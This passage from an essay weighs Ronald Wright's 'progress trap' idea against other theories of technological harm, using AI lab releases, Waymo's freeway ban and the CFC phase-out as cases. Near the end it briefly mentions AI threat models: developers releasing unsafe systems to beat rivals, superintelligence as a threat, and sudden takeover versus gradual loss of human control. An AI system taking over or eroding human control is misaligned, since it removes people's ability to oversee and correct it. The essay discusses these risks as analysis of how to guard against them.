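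The pressure to continue was plain throughout. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping." Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult. President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. This is what one would expect to see in a multipolar trap, although the agreement with Xi leaves open a possible way out.

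California acted more firmly against Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from freeways from 11 November. Three had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt near the construction site and no cars collided. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, where the order didn't apply.

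Waymo had tried to fix the problem before. It had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier. It suspended them in May 2026 because its cars were driving into closed sections, and began restoring them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Within four months the cars were entering construction zones again. The company was willing to suspend the service but quick to resume it, and a longer stop came only when a regulator with power over its permit imposed one.

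That power is less useful against more general AI. The dangerous behaviour on the freeway was visible, one company was responsible, and passengers could take another route. Few people had come to depend on a year-old service. Retreat was easy in both cases, so neither is evidence of what would happen once hospitals, companies and armies could no longer work without AI.

### Could AI help societies escape older traps?

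An advocate of AI might reply that refusing it would also be dangerous. The world already depends on fossil fuels and synthetic fertilizer, and AI might help find replacements. On this view, AI is a way out of progress traps and should not be counted as one.

Wright rejected this kind of reasoning about technology in general. In an interview with Jim Hoggan for The Narwhal, a Canadian news site, he said many people want to believe that more technology will solve the problems that technology has caused. He accepted that some advances offer "partial solutions, such as greater efficiency", but he feared that untried technologies would bring new dangers, such as genetically modified organisms that wipe out natural diversity or tiny machines that copy themselves. Neither has happened, though farmers have grown genetically modified crops for about thirty years.

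Wright's argument about limits is better. Much of the irrigation in the western United States uses ancient groundwater that rain hardly replaces. Pumping makes the region look prosperous while draining the water it depends on. An AI that found more groundwater, or ran the pumps more cheaply, would have the same effect. Wright also thought there was enough for everyone to live modestly if the rich consumed less, so he regarded the remaining problems as political. Even with better machines, people would still have to decide who should give something up.

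But technology can lower the cost of giving something up. If AI cut the cost of retreat in the invented example from 600 to 400, even the government that counted only one year would turn back, because it would gain 90. Cheap clean power could make coal less costly to give up in the same way. Advice alone would have helped the Sumerians much less, because they had too many people to feed.

Wright's objection is therefore overstated if it means that new technology can't provide a way out of an old trap. It still applies to AI that mainly helps people extract more resources. Even when AI does provide a way out, it may become harder to give up, as it would for a country that can do without coal only because AI runs its power grid.

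## Does the idea add anything to other arguments about dangerous technology?

Other writers have offered different explanations of why useful technologies do harm. Economists have written about externalities since at least the 1920s, and the Collingridge dilemma dates from 1980. Joseph Tainter published his theory of complexity and collapse in 1988. In 1996 the historian Edward Tenner wrote about "revenge effects", in which a technology undoes some of its own benefit. Fifteen years after Wright's lectures, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, considered inventions that would almost certainly devastate a world governed as loosely as this one.

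| Idea | Cause of the harm | Expected result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress trap | Success spreads a practice until people can't easily give it up | Disaster past a certain scale | Restraint while people can still afford it |
| Externality | The harm falls on people outside the decision | Too much of the harmful activity | Taxes, lawsuits, regulation |
| Collingridge dilemma | People learn the effects only once a technology is in wide use | Late and costly control | Technologies that are easy to change |
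| Revenge effects | A technology disturbs a complex system | New problems, often slow ones | Caution |
| Diminishing returns on complexity | Each new layer of organisation costs more and solves less | Fragility, then collapse into simpler societies | Simplification, or a new source of energy |
| Vulnerable world | An invention makes mass destruction easy or rewarding | Devastation under present institutions | Much stronger policing and global governance |

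### How the theories differ

An externality can arise without any earlier success. A factory that dumps waste in a river does harm from its first day, and economists expect only that the factory will produce too much. A progress trap can also occur without an externality, since the government in the invented example stays in its trap even though it bears all the harm itself.

Collingridge comes closer to Wright, since his dilemma covers people becoming dependent on a technology before they understand it. But the dilemma doesn't imply disaster, and it applies to an awkward keyboard layout as well as to failing harvests. Tainter's theory does describe disaster, but it doesn't require a harmful technology. In his view, a society can exhaust itself by adding officials, soldiers and specialists to deal with each new problem.

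Tenner's revenge effects are narrower than side effects. According to Farnam Street's *When Technology Takes Revenge*, a summary of his book, a side effect counts only if it reverses the technology's benefit for at least some users. Pesticides, for example, can breed resistant insects or kill the pests' predators. Tenner thought that tools rarely had such effects before the Industrial Revolution, because they extended what a person could do and weren't parts of a larger system. Sumer is evidence against his dating, but it fits his reasoning, because its irrigation was a system in which water from one field could ruin another.

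Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He counts civilization as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. A black ball might let small groups destroy cities, give a state reason to strike first, or cause a terrible accident, and none of these requires a long chain of successes.

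His fourth kind of danger, which he calls "worse global warming", is much more like a progress trap. Many people each do a little damage because it pays, and the total is catastrophic. Suppose an action saves each person a small share of yearly income, but devastates civilization if half the world does it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became more altruistic and would act only for a saving of 2%, that would help only when the saving was between those two figures. He therefore expects more from global governance than from better motives.

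### What Wright might add

Wright's most distinctive claim is that success itself causes the danger. Parts of this are older, including the Malthusian trap, which Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, described in Clearer Thinking's *What causes progress?* (2021). For thousands of years, better techniques made populations larger instead of richer, because they grew until they strained the land again. Wright adds that the benefit that persuades people to expand also supports the growth that makes retreat so difficult. Collingridge described the dependence and Malthus described the population growth, but none of the older theories in the table contains the whole sequence.

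If Wright is right, a good record at small scale is weak evidence of safety at large scale. In the invented example, yearly harm is 0.1x², where x is the scale, so a scale of 10 brings 10 units of harm. A technology whose yearly harm is x would do the same harm at that scale, and nobody could distinguish the two by comparing their records there. At a scale of 100, the first would do 1,000 units of harm a year and the second 100.

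But someone who also checked at 20 would find 40 units of harm in one case and 20 in the other. A record is better evidence when people have watched a technology grow and its harm appears quickly. It is poor evidence when the harm builds slowly, like salt in a field, or begins only past some threshold. Bostrom imagines a climate in which greenhouse gases accumulate with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply. With that qualification, this is the most useful of Wright's additions.

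His claim that the people who gain from a system block its reform is much less original. In 2019 Wright said that more than 2,200 billionaires, worth nearly $10 trillion together, used their money to influence governments, elections and the media. Economists already had a simple explanation for resistance to reform. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives it in *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025), where he writes that those responsible for an externality have no incentive to pay for a remedy, so regulators or courts have to compel them.

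Established interests can also block the way out of a trap. In Capitalisn't's interview *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey gave the example of Kodak. A company is less likely to launch a new product that would take sales from an existing one. Bostrom's example of the 1% saving shows that ordinary people can also cause a disaster without help from an elite.

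The third possible addition is that a worldwide civilization leaves people nowhere outside it to retreat to. The mathematician John von Neumann made this point in a 1955 essay, which Michael Nielsen quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Von Neumann wrote that technology now affected the whole earth, so people could no longer absorb its acceleration by "an extension of the area of operations". Tainter also expected any future collapse to be global. Wright's contribution was to use this point to explain why the recovery of earlier civilizations is less reassuring today.

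### Can anyone recognise a trap in time?

A progress trap is easy to identify after it has caused harm. Clinton Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, finds that courts and legislatures mostly wait for evidence of harm before they act. Even people whose job is to spot dangers can miss them. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes how Pyotr Ufimtsev, working in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it for their stealth bomber.

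Still, Sandberg thinks dangers are easier to foresee when they come from a technology's defining feature, as with the atomic bomb, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. People can also notice growing dependence and rising harm in advance, but they can't know whether these will end in disaster, so they can only identify a possible trap beforehand.

Wright's definition refers to "a certain scale" but gives no way to find it. In 2019 he cited calculations that for at least 30 years humanity had been taking more from nature than it could sustain. Yet by his own account, in the 15 years after his lectures the population grew by 1.4 billion and perhaps a billion of the poorest people became somewhat better off. Either people are using up nature's reserves, as Wright believes, or the calculations set the limit too low. His theory can't settle which is true, because that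 depends on measurements of soil, water and climate. The theory is therefore of little use for forecasting.

Many technologies have also spread without catastrophe. Mokyr says technical remedies for unexpected harm have worked more often than not, because people learn and adapt. Bostrom agrees that invention has been overwhelmingly beneficial so far, but he attributes the absence of a black ball to luck. Both have a point, since it was lucky that nuclear bombs need materials that are so hard to make, but getting lead out of petrol took deliberate effort.

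Finally, the idea doesn't distinguish AI from other inventions. Societies came to depend heavily on writing and printing, and no disaster followed. Anyone who thinks AI is different needs other arguments. Nielsen argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could speed up the discovery of other dangerous technologies and could become a threat itself. Bostrom adds that a leading developer might release an unsafe system to avoid losing to a more reckless rival. Mokyr doubts that AI threatens human survival, but says nobody yet understands it well enough to estimate its effects as scientists can with climate change. None of these arguments depends on a chain of successes.

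### How governments got rid of CFCs

Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930. They replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

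Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It first required countries to cut CFCs by about half. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing them by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with a few exemptions. By 2022, according to a United Nations assessment, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls. The assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

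Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. CFCs clearly met only the first condition. Fairly few chemical companies made them, but demand was strong and many governments had to agree. The treaty dealt with competition between countries by restricting trade with those that stayed out. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer countries pay for the change.

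Substitutes probably mattered most. People depended on refrigeration, but they didn't care which gas kept their food cold, so giving up CFCs was far easier than giving up irrigation would have been for Sumer. The ozone case shows that the world can reverse a harm that grows with scale, but lock-in was weak. Bostrom imagines a worse version in which CFCs were far more useful to industry and had dramatic but delayed effects on the climate. The real switch also caused a new problem, because some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well.

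Mokyr argues that planetary harms are harder to fix than local ones because countries have to act together. Yet the deadline for poorer countries to phase out CFCs came 11 years before the last country banned leaded petrol for cars. The ozone treaty set deadlines for every country, whereas each country could choose when to ban leaded petrol.

### The danger of stopping

Frey thinks the risk of not moving forward is "pretty high", because in an economy that doesn't grow, people can become richer only at someone else's expense. He accepts that some inventions, such as the cotton gin, did more harm than good, but says it is often hard to know beforehand which ones will. He also fears that established companies will capture any barriers to new technology. He says that by most estimates Europe's data protection law hurt small companies most, and that rules on AI could do the same. He would let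 institutions learn by trial and error, which is sensible when errors are reversible, but much less so when people come to depend on a technology before anyone notices the error.

Crawford worries that progress could slow, stop or reverse, as it did when past civilizations collapsed. In his account, living standards began their long rise only when invention outpaced population growth. If so, halting invention while the population is still growing could make people poorer, though falling birth rates reduce that danger. Bostrom goes further, saying that a complete halt to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation.

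These are strong arguments against a general halt, but Wright didn't propose one. In a passage that Evans quotes, Wright says only civilization can support anything like the present population. He opposed endless growth in consumption and wanted existing wealth "ploughed into solutions".

In a December 2004 review for Canada's *National Post*, Peter Foster accused Wright of not understanding how economies work and argued that markets are by nature "both moral and sustainable". He is partly right. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes, much as petroleum replaced whale oil. But his argument is weakest for harms that have no price, and these most need an answer. Nobody owned the ozone layer, so makers of CFCs paid nothing more as it thinned. Mokyr points out that economists have treated such costs as zero and so have overstated past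 growth in productivity.

### Restraint or better timing

Wright's remedy was for people to consume less and share more. He argued that even if clean energy replaced fossil fuels immediately, overpopulation, erosion and waste would remain. Multipolar traps make such restraint hard to achieve, and it does little to protect against a technology that is dangerous even when few people use it.

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, the order matters, because a defence is most useful if it arrives before the threat. Sandberg describes three kinds of protective technology. Some make the dangerous technology safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Others protect people from it, as seat belts do in cars. A third kind replaces it, as solar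 power can replace fossil fuels. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped.

This approach is easier to start than a ban, because one willing funder may be enough to develop a vaccine or a better way to screen orders for dangerous DNA, while a ban can fail if a single group defies it. But people often can't tell whether a general-purpose technology will do more good or harm, and Bostrom warns that some dangers may never have an adequate defence. For AI, Sandberg favours speeding up safety methods relative to capabilities, so that the methods are ready before very powerful systems arrive.

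Wright's idea suggests also asking whether a protective technology makes it easier to stop relying on the dangerous one. Carbon capture and solar power can both reduce emissions, but carbon capture gives a coal plant's owners a reason to keep it open, while solar power makes it cheaper to close. AI safety research could have a drawback similar to carbon capture's, because people will rely more on a system they have good reason to trust. Better safety methods could therefore make a sudden takeover less likely while hastening the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
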